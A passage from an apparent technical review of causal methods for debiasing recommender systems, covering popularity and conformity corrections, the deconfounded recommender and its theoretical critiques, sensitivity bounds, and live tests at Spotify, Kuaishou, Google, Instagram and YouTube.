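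TIDE's results moderately support its separation of quality from conformity. Leaving conformity out of training as well as ranking reduced the Douban figure from 0.465 to 0.444, so modelling conformity in training helped. But the learned quality values agreed only weakly with average ratings. On Douban, Kendall's τ was 0.13, meaning the two put a pair of items in the same order about 56% of the time. Popularity agreed even less with average ratings, with a τ of 0.04. On Ciao, giving every item the same quality value worked about as well as learning separate ones.

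The assumption about time can fail in both directions. In Music Lab, early luck could give a song a lasting lead, which TIDE would count as quality. Winter coats sell more in November because people need them, but TIDE would attribute the increase to conformity. Zhao and colleagues support the assumption by noting that many items get lower ratings when they are more popular, which they attribute to people following the crowd against their own taste. Heavy promotion could also lower ratings, without any conformity, by bringing in people the item doesn't suit. The ratings are also subject to selection bias.

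### Tests by other researchers

Each of these methods did well in the test its designers chose, but the tests measured different things. When Zhang and colleagues tested DICE on future clicks, it did no better than matrix factorisation on any of the three platforms. They point out that the original DICE test had removed most of the effect of popularity from the test data, whereas theirs kept it.

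DICE and MACR have performed poorly in more recent comparisons. Liu and colleagues included both in their 2026 study of the popularity direction, using ordinary logs from Amazon's bookshop, Yelp and Tmall. Added to matrix factorisation, both reduced accuracy on all three datasets. With LightGCN, MACR cut the accuracy measure by more than half on the Amazon and Yelp data, while DICE improved it slightly on Yelp and lowered it on the other two. However, testing on ordinary logs favours methods that recommend popular items, which puts methods that remove popularity at a disadvantage.

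In their 2026 paper on propensity weights, Zhu and colleagues used tests in which items were balanced or nearly balanced in popularity, which should favour DICE and MACR. Two of the six datasets were the MovieLens and Netflix data released with DICE. The table gives recall in the top 20 for versions of matrix factorisation.

| | DICE | MACR | Softmax loss, no correction | Zhu and colleagues' method |
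|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.116 |
| Google Local | 0.194 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.212 |
| Gowalla | 0.153 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.197 |
| Yelp | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.063 |
| MovieLens | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.198 |
| Netflix | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.139 | 0.165 |

On four of the six, a model with a softmax loss and no correction for popularity beat both DICE and MACR. Some of the improvement that the original papers credited to causal reasoning could therefore have come from a better loss. This makes accuracy on balanced tests weak evidence for the graphs behind the two methods, though it doesn't refute them.

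Neither comparison includes PDA or TIDE. Both methods require the time of each click, so they can't be tested on the Yahoo song and coat datasets, the most common random-exposure datasets. KuaiRand, which mixes random videos with ordinary recommendations, would be a better choice. Researchers could train PD, PDA and TIDE on its ordinary clicks and check whether the models' match and quality terms predict responses to the random videos.

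## The deconfounded recommender: inferring hidden causes from who watched what

PDA, MACR, DICE and TIDE all correct for popularity, which anyone can count in a log. But a user's native language, income or friends can also affect both what they watch and how they rate it, and most logs record none of these. Merkov and colleagues argue that a platform may know everything that shaped its own recommendations. But it may not know how people find films elsewhere, and outside researchers usually have only the log. In *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018), Wang, Liang and colleagues proposed inferring the hidden causes from the pattern of who watched what. They published a shorter account with new results in *Causal Inference for Recommender Systems* (2020).

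### A hidden taste for horror

Suppose half of a site's users are horror fans, but the site doesn't know which half. Each fan has an 80% chance of watching any given horror film, and everyone else has a 20% chance. Fans give a new horror film 4.5 stars on average, and the others give it 2.5. If everyone watched it, the average would be 3.5. But fans make up 80% of the people who watch it, so the average recorded rating is 4.1.

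An analyst can infer who the fans are from the other films users have watched. Suppose the site has 11 other horror films and the analyst labels as fans all users who have watched at least six of them. The label will be wrong for about 1% of users. Averaging the new film's ratings within each group, then weighting the groups equally, gives an estimate of 3.54. With only three other films and a threshold of two, the label is wrong for 10% of users and the estimate is 3.79, about halfway between the average of the logged ratings and the true value.

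The label is a substitute confounder, a variable calculated from the viewing record that stands in for an unmeasured cause. The analyst can use it without knowing that it means "horror fan".

### One model for watching and one for rating

Wang and colleagues replace the label with the output of a factor model. Theirs is Poisson factorisation, a variant of matrix factorisation:

$$a_{ui} \sim \text{Poisson}(\pi_u^{\top}\lambda_i), \qquad \hat a_{ui} = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_u^{\top}\lambda_i \mid a\right]$$

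Here $a_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ has rated film $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_u$ and $\lambda_i$ are vectors of non-negative numbers. The reconstruction $\hat a_{ui}$ is roughly the probability that this user would have rated this film, estimated from the whole table $a$. Using a Poisson distribution makes the model much faster to fit. A Poisson variable can be larger than 1, but this rarely matters when most of the table is empty.

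The second model adds the reconstruction to ordinary matrix factorisation:

$$y_{ui}(a) = \theta_u^{\top}\beta_i \cdot a + \gamma_u\,\hat a_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

Here $y_{ui}(1)$ is the rating the user would give the film after watching it, $\theta_u$ and $\beta_i$ are the usual user and item vectors, and $\varepsilon_{ui}$ is random noise. The coefficient $\gamma_u$ describes how the user's ratings change with the substitute. The site ranks unwatched films by their predicted $y_{ui}(1)$.

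Wang and colleagues give the example of an American who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary model learns mainly from the westerns. Suppose $\gamma_u$ is 1, $\hat a$ is 0.8 for a western and 0.1 for a drama, and she gave both five stars. In the deconfounded model, the vectors then have to account for 4.2 stars for the western and 4.9 for the drama, so the model learns a stronger taste for Korean dramas.

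This is reasonable if $\hat a$ is low because the dramas are hard to find. But $\hat a$ could also be low because people with her viewing habits don't want to watch them, and we can't tell which from a table of who rated what.

The ranking also doesn't quite match the 2020 paper's stated aim of recommending films that people wouldn't otherwise watch. The predicted rating includes $\gamma_u \hat a_{ui}$, so a positive $\gamma_u$ raises the predicted ratings of films the user would probably have found anyway.

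In effect, $\hat a_{ui}$ is an estimated propensity, used as a model term instead of a weight. It also reflects popularity, because $\lambda_i$ tends to be larger for films that many people have rated. Like PDA, the method therefore gives popularity a separate term during training and restores it when ranking. But its theory concerns hidden traits of users, so it offers no reason to think the term separates a film's quality from its promotion.

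### Results on simulated and random-exposure data

In the 2020 simulation, 1,000 users had hidden traits that affected both which of 1,000 films they watched and how they rated them. Wang and colleagues varied how closely these traits matched the users' tastes. Across three base models, the deconfounded version ranked films better than the plain version or one with propensity weights. The differences were small. The test also favoured the deconfounded version, because the simulated users chose films according to a Poisson factor model much like the one the method fits.

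The tests on real data used the random-exposure ratings of Yahoo songs and coats. The table gives NDCG for existing users.

| Base model | Songs, plain | Songs, propensity weights | Songs, deconfounded | Coats, plain | Coats, propensity weights | Coats, deconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.719 | 0.714 | 0.721 |
| Poisson matrix factorisation | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 0.680 | 0.692 | 0.696 |
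| Weighted matrix factorisation | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.718 | 0.717 | 0.720 |

The deconfounded version came first every time, but except with the Poisson model it beat the plain version by only 0.002 to 0.004. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, gains that small on the coat data were within the usual variation between runs. For new users, the method did worse than its plain counterparts on 4 of the 12 scores in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that it outperformed them. With weighted matrix factorisation, for example, NDCG for coats fell from 0.799 to 0.766.

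The 2018 version reported a much larger gain on songs, from 0.772 to 0.819 with probabilistic matrix factorisation. Two years later the deconfounded score was almost the same, but the plain model's score had risen to 0.811. Most of the original gain may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

In the 2018 version, the correction also reduced the mean squared error of the predicted song ratings for all three base models. Even the lowest error, 1.45, was worse than the 1.11 from always guessing the average rating of the random songs, though the method had no access to that average. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues treat $a_{ui}$, which records ratings, as a record of exposure. If people mostly rate songs they like, the log has selection bias, and finding a hidden common cause doesn't remove it.

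On two MovieLens datasets, the method also reduced the error when every film counted equally, but those test ratings came from ordinary logs.

### What the argument requires

The method regards each film as a treatment, something whose effect the analyst wants to estimate. Having many treatments helps because a trait that affects people's choices of many films makes those choices correlate. In the horror example, the method uses those correlations to identify the fans.

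A confounder that affects only one film leaves no such trace, so the argument depends on the assumption that there are none, which can't be tested with the log. For example, someone who grew up in the town where a film is set may be more likely both to watch it and to enjoy it, but their other choices won't reveal why.

The viewing record must also determine the substitute exactly. The theorem in the 2018 version meets this condition by letting the number of films go to infinity. In the test data, the average Yahoo user had rated about 20 songs and each coat shopper 24 coats, so the estimates of their hidden traits were probably closer to the three-film case than to the theorem's infinite limit.

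Finally, the factor model has to be correct. Once the hidden traits are known, watching one film must not change the chance of watching another. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019), Wang and Blei, who developed the general method behind the recommender, advise against using that method when treatments affect one another. A working recommender creates this situation. Someone with no special interest in horror who watches one horror film may then see ten more on their home page, watch six and look like a fan. This is a serious problem because the method would have to cope with this feedback loop in use.

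### Whole histories and single films

The general method, called the deconfounder, estimates the effects of many treatments on one outcome, such as the effects of many actors on a film's revenue. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018) claims that a good factor model necessarily captures every confounder that affects several treatments, and that analysts can check whether their model is good enough.

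D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, proved that this isn't enough to identify the treatments' joint effect. An effect is identified if only one value fits the data and the assumptions. Suppose 20% of users are horror fans. Among people with a certain viewing history, half are fans, and 60% liked the last film they watched. Perhaps all the fans and 20% of the others liked it, or perhaps 20% of the fans and all the others did. Both cases fit the log equally well, but if everyone on the site had that history, 36% would like the film in the first case and 84% in the second.

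Adding more films makes it clearer who the fans are. But once a history shows for certain that someone is a fan, no non-fan has that history, so there are no data on how a non-fan would respond to it. This violates overlap (or positivity), the requirement that every group have some chance of receiving every treatment. In *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), Imai and Jiang also conclude that the general method needs further restrictions.

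These objections concern the effect of a whole viewing history, whereas the recommender estimates ratings for one film at a time. Wang and colleagues rely on a narrower result, Theorem 7 of the general paper, and say that D'Amour's examples don't contradict it. *Comment: Reflections on the Deconfounder* (D'Amour, 2019) explains that for this result to hold, the user's other films must be enough to reveal the hidden trait, and people with and without the trait must sometimes watch the film in question. The horror calculation works this way. D'Amour's proof therefore doesn't rule out the recommender, but the recommender depends on how well the other films reveal the trait.

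### Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's coins

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, also rejected Theorem 7. The deconfounder looks for a variable that makes the treatments independent of one another. Ogburn and her colleagues object that such a variable doesn't make the treatments independent of how people would respond to them, as removing confounding requires.

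Their counterexample amounts to tossing two coins and recording whether the results differ. The coins are independent, and neither result alone helps predict whether they differ, but the two together determine it. A third, unrelated coin would qualify as a substitute confounder because the first two are independent given its result, but adjusting for it would have no effect.

Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied that the third coin violates their assumptions, because the treatments must determine the substitute and the first two coins give no information about the third. They also restated their assumptions, partly in a form suggested by Imai and Jiang. Ogburn and colleagues then accepted that the substitute controls for confounding under the restated assumptions, though they called the result unsurprising.

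But Ogburn and colleagues found a new fault in the theorems, which use the expected outcome when the treatments have one value and the substitute has another. If the treatments determine the substitute, some of those combinations are impossible. Ogburn and colleagues compare this to asking what happens when $A = 1$ and $A^2 = 10$. For a single film, D'Amour's condition avoids the contradiction because the substitute comes from the user's other films, so a fan and a non-fan can both watch that film.

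### Does the factor model add anything?

A substitute confounder calculated from the treatments adds no information to them. In *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) proved that whenever the deconfounder works in the limit of infinitely many treatments, a sufficiently flexible regression of the outcome on all the treatments works too. They reran all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither approach reliably did better.

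Both approaches also failed on Wang and Blei's main example, the effect of actors on film revenue. The approaches estimated that cameos by the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who appears for about 200 seconds in Marvel films, had brought in $15.5 billion. Adjusting for each film's budget gave far more sensible results. A budget affects many casting decisions, so it is the kind of confounder the factor model should have captured.

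The recommender equivalent of the simpler regression would predict ratings directly from the list of films each user has watched. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a model in their comparisons, so their tests can't show that the separate factor model is necessary.

Grimmer and colleagues also examined the version based on Theorem 7, which keeps the treatment of interest and the substitute but drops the other treatments. If the dropped treatments affect the outcome, they can bias the estimate even with infinitely many treatments. In the recommender, this would happen if watching other films changed how someone rates this one. That effect is probably small for most pairs of films, so the objection is weaker against the recommender than against the general method, but it may matter for sequels or for someone's tenth horror film in a month.

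Another of their results, which applies fully here, is that a hidden cause can be pinned down only if it strongly affects more and more treatments as the catalogue grows. A trait that influences the choice of only a dozen films will remain uncertain even if the site adds a million others.

Wang and Blei accept some of the limits. In their 2019 reply, they acknowledged that the method reduces confounding but makes estimates noisier. In 2020 they added that it is "not a turnkey solution" and doesn't excuse researchers from trying to measure confounders.

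### What extra information can provide

D'Amour suggests adding proxies, variables that the hidden trait affects but that play no part in the effect under study. *Multiple Causes* (2019) argues that some treatments can serve as proxies for others. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) instead uses facts about users that many datasets already include. On simulated data, its method recovered the hidden confounder better than the deconfounder did. The result depends on those facts being valid proxies, which a site can't fully check.

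An instrumental variable affects people's response to a film only by changing whether they watch it. Suppose a site pins a film to the top of the page for a random half of its users. In that half, 30% of all users watch the film and 20% like it, compared with 10% and 8% in the other half. The pin raised the share who watched by 20 percentage points and the share who liked the film by 12, so about 60% of the extra viewers liked it. Among those who watched without the pin, 80% liked it, because they were keener to begin with.

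This estimate covers only people who watched because of the pin, and it fails if they take the pin as a sign of quality and so rate the film higher. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* describes proxies as easier to find than instruments in recommendation data.

Methods that use a sample of responses to randomly shown items require fewer assumptions. According to the related-work section of *PUID*, some use the sample to adjust the weights on an ordinary log, while others train a model on the sample and pass its predictions to a second model trained on the log. Because the sample is usually small, the first model's predictions are noisy.

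### Bounds on hidden confounding

Sensitivity analysis doesn't try to recover the hidden cause. The analyst assumes a limit on its strength and works out which conclusions survive. In the Robust Deconfounder, a 2022 method by Sihao Ding and colleagues that *PUID* builds on, a hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds of a response being recorded by at most $\Gamma$. If $p$ is the propensity estimated from known facts, the correct inverse-propensity weight $w$ must satisfy

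$$1 + \frac{1/p - 1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; w \;\le\; 1 + \Gamma\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

When $p$ is 20%, the usual weight is 5. If $\Gamma$ is 2, the true propensity could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, and the weight from 3 to 9. The model trains against whichever permitted weights make its total error largest. In the plain weighted version, errors are never negative, so the largest weight is always the worst case, and the method uses 9 instead of 5.

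One value of $\Gamma$ for the whole site may be too cautious for users with detailed profiles and too lax for those with empty ones. *PUID* therefore proposes a separate limit for each user-item pair, based on how much known user and item features reduce uncertainty about which responses get recorded. The idea is that when these features explain exposure well, less is left for hidden causes to explain.

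The printed formula does the opposite:

$$\Gamma_{ui} = \alpha\left[H(o) - H(o \mid x_u)\right] + \beta\left[H(o \mid x_u) - H(o \mid x_u, x_i)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty about whether a response is recorded ($o$), and $x_u$ and $x_i$ are the known features. The more these features reduce that uncertainty, the larger $\Gamma_{ui}$ becomes, which permits stronger hidden confounding. But $\Gamma_{ui}$ can also drop below 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 5$, values used on the coat data, and reductions of 0.05 in each bracket, it is 0.35, which puts the lower limit on the weight above the upper one. The code may differ from the formula, but the published explanation doesn't account for the results.

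The table gives NDCG on random-exposure or nearly complete data, for the top 5 songs or coats and the top 50 videos.

| | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.592 | 0.543 | 0.662 |
| Propensity weights | 0.600 | 0.553 | 0.668 |
| Propensity weights, one bound | 0.608 | 0.571 | 0.670 |
| Propensity weights, *PUID* | 0.618 | 0.574 | 0.670 |
| Doubly robust | 0.609 | 0.574 | 0.674 |
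| Doubly robust, one bound | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.641 |
| Doubly robust, *PUID* | 0.617 | 0.575 | 0.652 |

Separate limits always did at least as well as a single one, but the gains were at most about 0.01. On KuaiRec, the ordinary doubly robust method beat both of its bounded versions, and a multi-task form of propensity weighting scored highest, at 0.698. On the song and coat datasets, the "known features" came from matrix factorisation, so *PUID*, like the deconfounded recommender, relied on the log itself for information about hidden causes.

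*PUID* also deletes between 10% and 80% of the training records at random to simulate stronger hidden confounding, but this only makes the data scarcer. With 80% deleted, a single bound did better than separate ones on the coat data, by 0.574 to 0.546 with propensity weights. A test of hidden confounding would need to remove a known cause of both exposure and response, such as the users' ages, and then check whether the bounds made up for its absence.

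## Spotify's live test: song vectors that carry less about the listener

*PUID* tries to limit the damage from causes that a platform hasn't recorded. But Spotify has recorded many of the facts its recommender uses, such as what each listener has played. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) uses such facts to correct what a model learns about songs. The method needs only ordinary logs, and the researchers tested it on millions of Spotify users.

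### A tag that seems to matter

Suppose runners finish 80% of the songs they start and other people finish 40%. An old recommender sent songs tagged "gym" mostly to runners, who account for 90% of the plays of tagged songs but 10% of the plays of other songs. The tag has no effect on whether anyone finishes a song, but in the log, people finished 76% of the tagged songs and 44% of the rest. A model trained on this log may treat the tag as making people more likely to finish a song, and then overestimate how often people who don't run will finish gym songs.

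Ordinary test data won't reveal the mistake, because the tag is still associated with runners in that data. The mistake does harm when the new recommender scores songs that the old one would rarely have recommended to that listener.

A standard model won't necessarily learn such a shortcut, although Felekis and colleagues write that it will. Their models also receive data about the listener, and if those data identify runners, the tag adds no information. A flexible model with enough data would therefore ignore it. A model is more likely to use the tag when data are limited, or when the listener's influence is hard to work out from the recorded facts and easier to predict from the tag.

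### A penalty on mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

$H$ is entropy. If runners account for half of all plays, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given play came from a runner. Knowing whether the song has the tag reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the service had assigned songs at random, the mutual information would be 0.

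Let $T$ be the song, $g(T)$ its vector, $Z$ what the service knows about the listener and the session, and $Y$ the outcome, such as whether the listener finishes the song. Felekis and colleagues look for the vector that maximises

$$J(g) = I(g(T);Y \mid Z) - \lambda\, I(g(T);Z)$$

The first term measures how much the vector adds to a prediction of the outcome when the model already knows the listener. The second measures how much the vector reveals about the listener, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for revealing it.

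The argument for this objective divides a song's features into those that affect the outcome, $T_C$, and those that don't, $T_N$. It makes two assumptions:

- Given $T_C$ and the listener, $T_N$ provides no further information about the outcome.
- $T_N$ reveals something about the listener that $T_C$ doesn't.

Adding $T_N$ to the vector then leaves the first term of $J$ unchanged and increases the penalty, so the ideal vector scores higher by

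$$J(T_C) - J(T_C,T_N) = \lambda\, I(T_N;Z \mid T_C) > 0$$

Suppose tempo does affect whether people finish a song. Tempo provides 0.3 bits about the outcome and 0.2 bits about the listener, and the gym tag provides a further 0.4 bits about the listener. With $\lambda = 0.25$, a vector with both features scores 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, while a vector with tempo alone scores 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25.

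Recording tempo is also penalized, because runners like fast songs and the old recommender gave them more of those. If $\lambda$ is above 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, an empty vector scores higher than one that records the tempo. A large $\lambda$ therefore removes real information about taste. Felekis and colleagues prove that a small enough $\lambda$ preserves everything in $T_C$, provided that any compression of $T_C$ would lose some useful information. However, nobody can calculate the threshold from a log.

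They recommend raising $\lambda$ from zero and keeping the largest value that doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary validation data by more than a chosen amount. This is a sensible precaution, but losing a shortcut can also reduce accuracy on that data, so a drop doesn't show which kind of information the model has lost.

The objective also addresses only exposure that depends on the listener, which is one part of the problem with popular items. If a service promotes a song equally to everyone, the song's extra plays carry no information about who is listening, so the penalty does not push the model to discount them.

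### Training with a critic

Neither term can be calculated exactly from a log, so Felekis and colleagues approximate them. For the first, they use ordinary training to predict the outcome. For the second, they add another neural network, called a critic, which is trained to match each song's vector with the listener who received the song.

Suppose the critic has four listeners to choose from. If it gives each a 25% probability, the song's vector hasn't improved its prediction, and the estimated mutual information is 0. If it consistently gives the right listener 50%, the estimate is 1 bit.

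Training uses gradients, which show how to change each number in a network to reduce its error. The critic is updated with its gradients and gets better at matching. To make the song vectors less useful to the critic, Felekis and colleagues use a gradient reversal layer, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer passes the song's vector to the critic unchanged but multiplies the gradient that comes back by $-\lambda$, so the vector changes in the direction that makes the critic worse.

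The recommender still receives the listener's data separately, so it can personalise. The service uses the critic only during training, so the correction adds no delay when someone opens the app.

A critic can also fail because it estimates mutual information poorly. Its estimate is a lower bound, so pushing it down doesn't guarantee that the true value falls. Felekis and colleagues therefore track an upper bound as well. In the Spotify model, the upper bound after the correction was at most a fifth of the lower bound without it, which implies at least a fivefold reduction. But the upper bound is only guaranteed for a perfect critic, so the fivefold reduction isn't certain.

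### Two tests with known shortcuts

Felekis and colleagues first tested the corrected model on simulated data with ten features per item, five of which affected the outcome. When they changed only the other five, the corrected model's predictions barely changed, while an ordinary model's predictions did change. The corrected model was at least as accurate as the ordinary one.

The second used real user and video features from KuaiRand, the log of randomly shown videos, with simulated clicks. Felekis and colleagues added a code from 1 to 16 to each video shown. The code had no effect on clicks, but in the training data it usually matched the user's group, one of 16 based on how readily users clicked. The link strength they report implies a match about 86% of the time. They then tested the models on the same users, videos and clicks, first with codes linked to users in this way and then with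 random codes.

The table gives averages over 100 runs. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. NDCG covers the top 5 videos.

| | AUC, linked codes | AUC, random codes | NDCG, random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.7249 | 0.6914 | 0.4501 |
| Ideal inverse-propensity weights | 0.7079 | 0.7078 | 0.4678 |
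| Codes randomised during training | 0.7243 | 0.7243 | 0.4717 |
| Felekis and colleagues' method | 0.7218 | 0.7212 | 0.4676 |

The new method scores 0.003 lower when the shortcut still works and avoids nearly all of the loss when it stops working. The ideal weights use the true probabilities of each code, which a real site wouldn't have. They also make a mismatched example count more than 90 times as much as a matched one, so a small part of the data dominates the training. Even so, they ranked equally well for individual users, and the new method beat them only on AUC.

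The test suits the method well. Felekis and colleagues made clicks depend mainly on a complicated function of the user's features, and the code gave the model a simple summary of that function. They also supplied every user feature that affected clicks, so there was no hidden confounding. The result shows that the method can remove a strong shortcut of this kind, but it doesn't show how common such shortcuts are in real logs.

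### Two weeks on Spotify

The live test compared two versions of the model that ranks songs for a personalised playlist feature. The corrected version used a critic to make each song's representation less informative about the listener and the session. Both versions had the same capacity and did about equally well on ordinary offline data. The results cover two weeks.

| | Change | 95% confidence interval |
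|---|---|---|
| Tracks streamed | +0.75% | +0.54% to +0.96% |
| Tracks skipped | −0.61% | −0.74% to −0.47% |
| Minutes played | +0.50% | +0.27% to +0.73% |

That is an extra half hour for every 100 hours of listening. Felekis and colleagues say the gains are of the same order of magnitude as those from rebuilding the whole ranking model.

A live test avoids the exposure bias in offline test data. The intervals are well away from zero, so this is strong evidence that the new model increased listening. It is weaker evidence about why, because a penalty can also help by stopping a model from memorising its log, whether or not it removes confounding. A third group, whose model had an equally strong penalty on irrelevant information, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

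Felekis and colleagues acknowledge that Spotify's data almost certainly leave out some confounders. The penalty can't remove a link that passes only through an unrecorded confounder, such as a friend's tip. The gains suggest that incomplete data are still useful.

### More listening and better listening

More streams and fewer skips are encouraging, but people may skip less when a playlist is familiar or when they aren't paying attention. The published results don't include satisfaction, discovery, or how plays were spread among artists. They also cover only one feature, so some of the extra minutes may have shifted from other parts of the app.

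Averages can also mislead by hiding opposite effects on different listeners. In the earlier podcast experiment, Holtz and colleagues estimated that the 29% rise in streams came from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried a podcast, and that those who would have streamed one anyway streamed slightly fewer.

Another Spotify test shows why a stream after a recommendation isn't always an effect of it. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used data from a standing experiment in which Spotify withholds some recommendations at random. They trained a model to predict how likely someone was to stream an item after a recommendation and how likely they were to find it without one. Spotify then recommended an item only if the first probability was high and the second was low. Over two weeks, this cut recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended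 content changed by −0.37%, with an interval from −0.86% to +0.21%.

The test shows that Spotify could drop about 7% of recommendations with little loss. Vlontzos and colleagues infer that the other 93% were reaching people who wouldn't have found the content themselves, but that doesn't follow, because they chose the cut-offs partly to meet a target for reducing recommendations.

### Methods that need random exposure

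Felekis and colleagues need only ordinary logs, an advantage over CausE, an earlier method from *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation* (Bonner and Vasile, 2017) that also needs a small sample of random exposure. CausE gives each product two vectors, one learned from the ordinary log and one from the random sample. Penalizing the difference between the vectors keeps them close, so the large log supplies detail and the random sample limits the log's bias.

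On MovieLens, the best version of CausE reached an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.768 for a similar model that pooled the two kinds of data. But Bonner and Vasile didn't run a live test, and they made their "random" sample by keeping fewer ratings of popular films from an ordinary log, so it has the same weakness as the DICE test data.

*ConAlign* uses real random exposure. Kuaishou's app occasionally puts a randomly chosen video at a random position in the feed. This randomization is permanent, so the correction can keep up with changing tastes. The paper reports that accuracy, retention and the variety of people's interests all improved in the live test.

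### Interest and conformity at Kuaishou

An earlier live test on the same app concerned conformity. *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) proposes DCCL, which, like DICE, learns separate vectors for interest and conformity. It uses contrastive learning, which moves a user's vectors closer to those of a video the user watched and away from those of videos other people watched. Zhao and colleagues intend a click on an unpopular video to count mainly towards interest and a click on a popular one to count more towards conformity.

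The printed formulas don't achieve this because they put the popularity weight inside a logarithm, where it adds a constant to the loss and has no effect on training. The code may differ. In the printed formulas, popularity affects only the choice of comparisons for the conformity vectors. Those comparisons leave out any video more popular than the one the user watched.

In a five-day test, DCCL raised the share of recommended videos that people watched past a set length by 7.4% and the share they liked by 41.8%, compared with MACR. The gain in watching was larger for unpopular videos. Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals. All the models in the test were simple ones that used only user and video identities, so the gains are relative to another research method, not to Kuaishou's full recommender.

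Felekis and colleagues also tried DCCL on the altered KuaiRand data, where its AUC fell from 0.7248 to 0.6912, much like the uncorrected model's. The shortcut in those data was unrelated to popularity, so the drop isn't evidence against DCCL's treatment of conformity.

### Changing the order of the lessons

Google tested a correction that changes when a model learns from popular videos. Curriculum learning trains a model on easy examples first and hard ones later. Bhadury, Rungta and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations*, treat popular videos as easy because the log contains so much data about them. Their main version gives each example the weight

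$$w = 1 + \alpha(2p-1)(2d-1)$$

where $p$ runs from 0 to 1 over a training cycle of less than a day, $d$ is the video's difficulty and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight of the least popular videos rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during each cycle, while that of the most popular falls from about 1.13 to 0.87. Over a full cycle, every video's average weight is 1, before a further adjustment that keeps the average within each batch constant. The method therefore changes the order of learning more than the total attention each video gets.

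In a seven-day test on a short-video service, this version raised a measure of user satisfaction by 0.54% and engagement with the newest videos by 5.70%. It was compared with an existing model that already corrected for popularity by giving popular videos less weight. Removing the existing correction without replacing it made the live results worse. Filtering out easy examples altogether after one or three days of training lowered satisfaction by about 0.7%, so popular videos evidently contain information that the model needs.

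The curriculum slightly lowered the offline accuracy of a model that picks candidates for the final ranking, but in a two-week live test, the number of unique engagements with the videos that model supplied rose by 7.7%. Bhadury and colleagues think the model scored lower offline because it had learned more about less popular videos, while popular ones dominate the offline test. They report neither a loss nor a gain in overall engagement, so some of the extra engagements may have replaced ones that other candidate models would have supplied.

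### Keeping the original prediction on Instagram

The most direct live evidence on whether to remove popularity and habit comes from Instagram. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a prediction with a baseline, such as the average time people spend on a post or how often this viewer normally shares things, and adds a separate term that rewards posts for exceeding that baseline. For each of six such terms, the researchers randomly assigned users to four versions of the ranking formula, which included the original prediction, the new term, both or neither.

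Using both the original and corrected predictions beat using either alone in 11 of 13 comparisons. In one case, the original prediction of viewing time raised the number of visits to the app by 0.054%, the term for exceeding the post's average raised it by 0.042%, and the two together raised it by 0.083%. All three changes were statistically significant. The results count against replacing a prediction with a corrected one instead of using both, at least when the aim is engagement.

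Chen and colleagues chose the weights for the new terms while the original predictions were still in the formula and didn't readjust them after removing those predictions, which gives the combination an advantage. They also make no causal claim for the new terms, since a post's average viewing time can reflect quality as well as past exposure.

### Measuring exposure

None of these engagement figures shows whether exposure became fairer. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) reports a more useful measure from a seven-day test of a new way to find candidate videos. Total views of videos with fewer than 5,000 earlier views rose by 279%, while views of those with at least 100,000 fell by 2%. The less-viewed videos started from a low base, so the percentages exaggerate how much attention moved, but they show its direction. A similar breakdown by artist would show whether Spotify's correction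 helped lesser-known musicians.

YouTube has measured the balance between familiar and new videos. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, divide each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos equally familiar to the viewer. They report that the share of watch time spent on new content rose by 0.83 percentage points, but the printed confidence interval, −0.08 to +0.10, doesn't contain that estimate. The same problem affects their method's other three results, so the size of the effect is unclear.

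Results from a short test on a small share of users can also differ from those of a full launch. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe changes at the games platform Roblox that looked neutral or slightly positive in tests and did better after launch. They suggest that creators adapted to the changes and that the content the changes favoured built up an audience, though they give no figures. Tests could also overestimate the benefit of other changes. Spotify's corrected model learned from a log shaped by the old recommender, and the two-week test was too short to show what the model would learn from a log shaped by its own recommendations.
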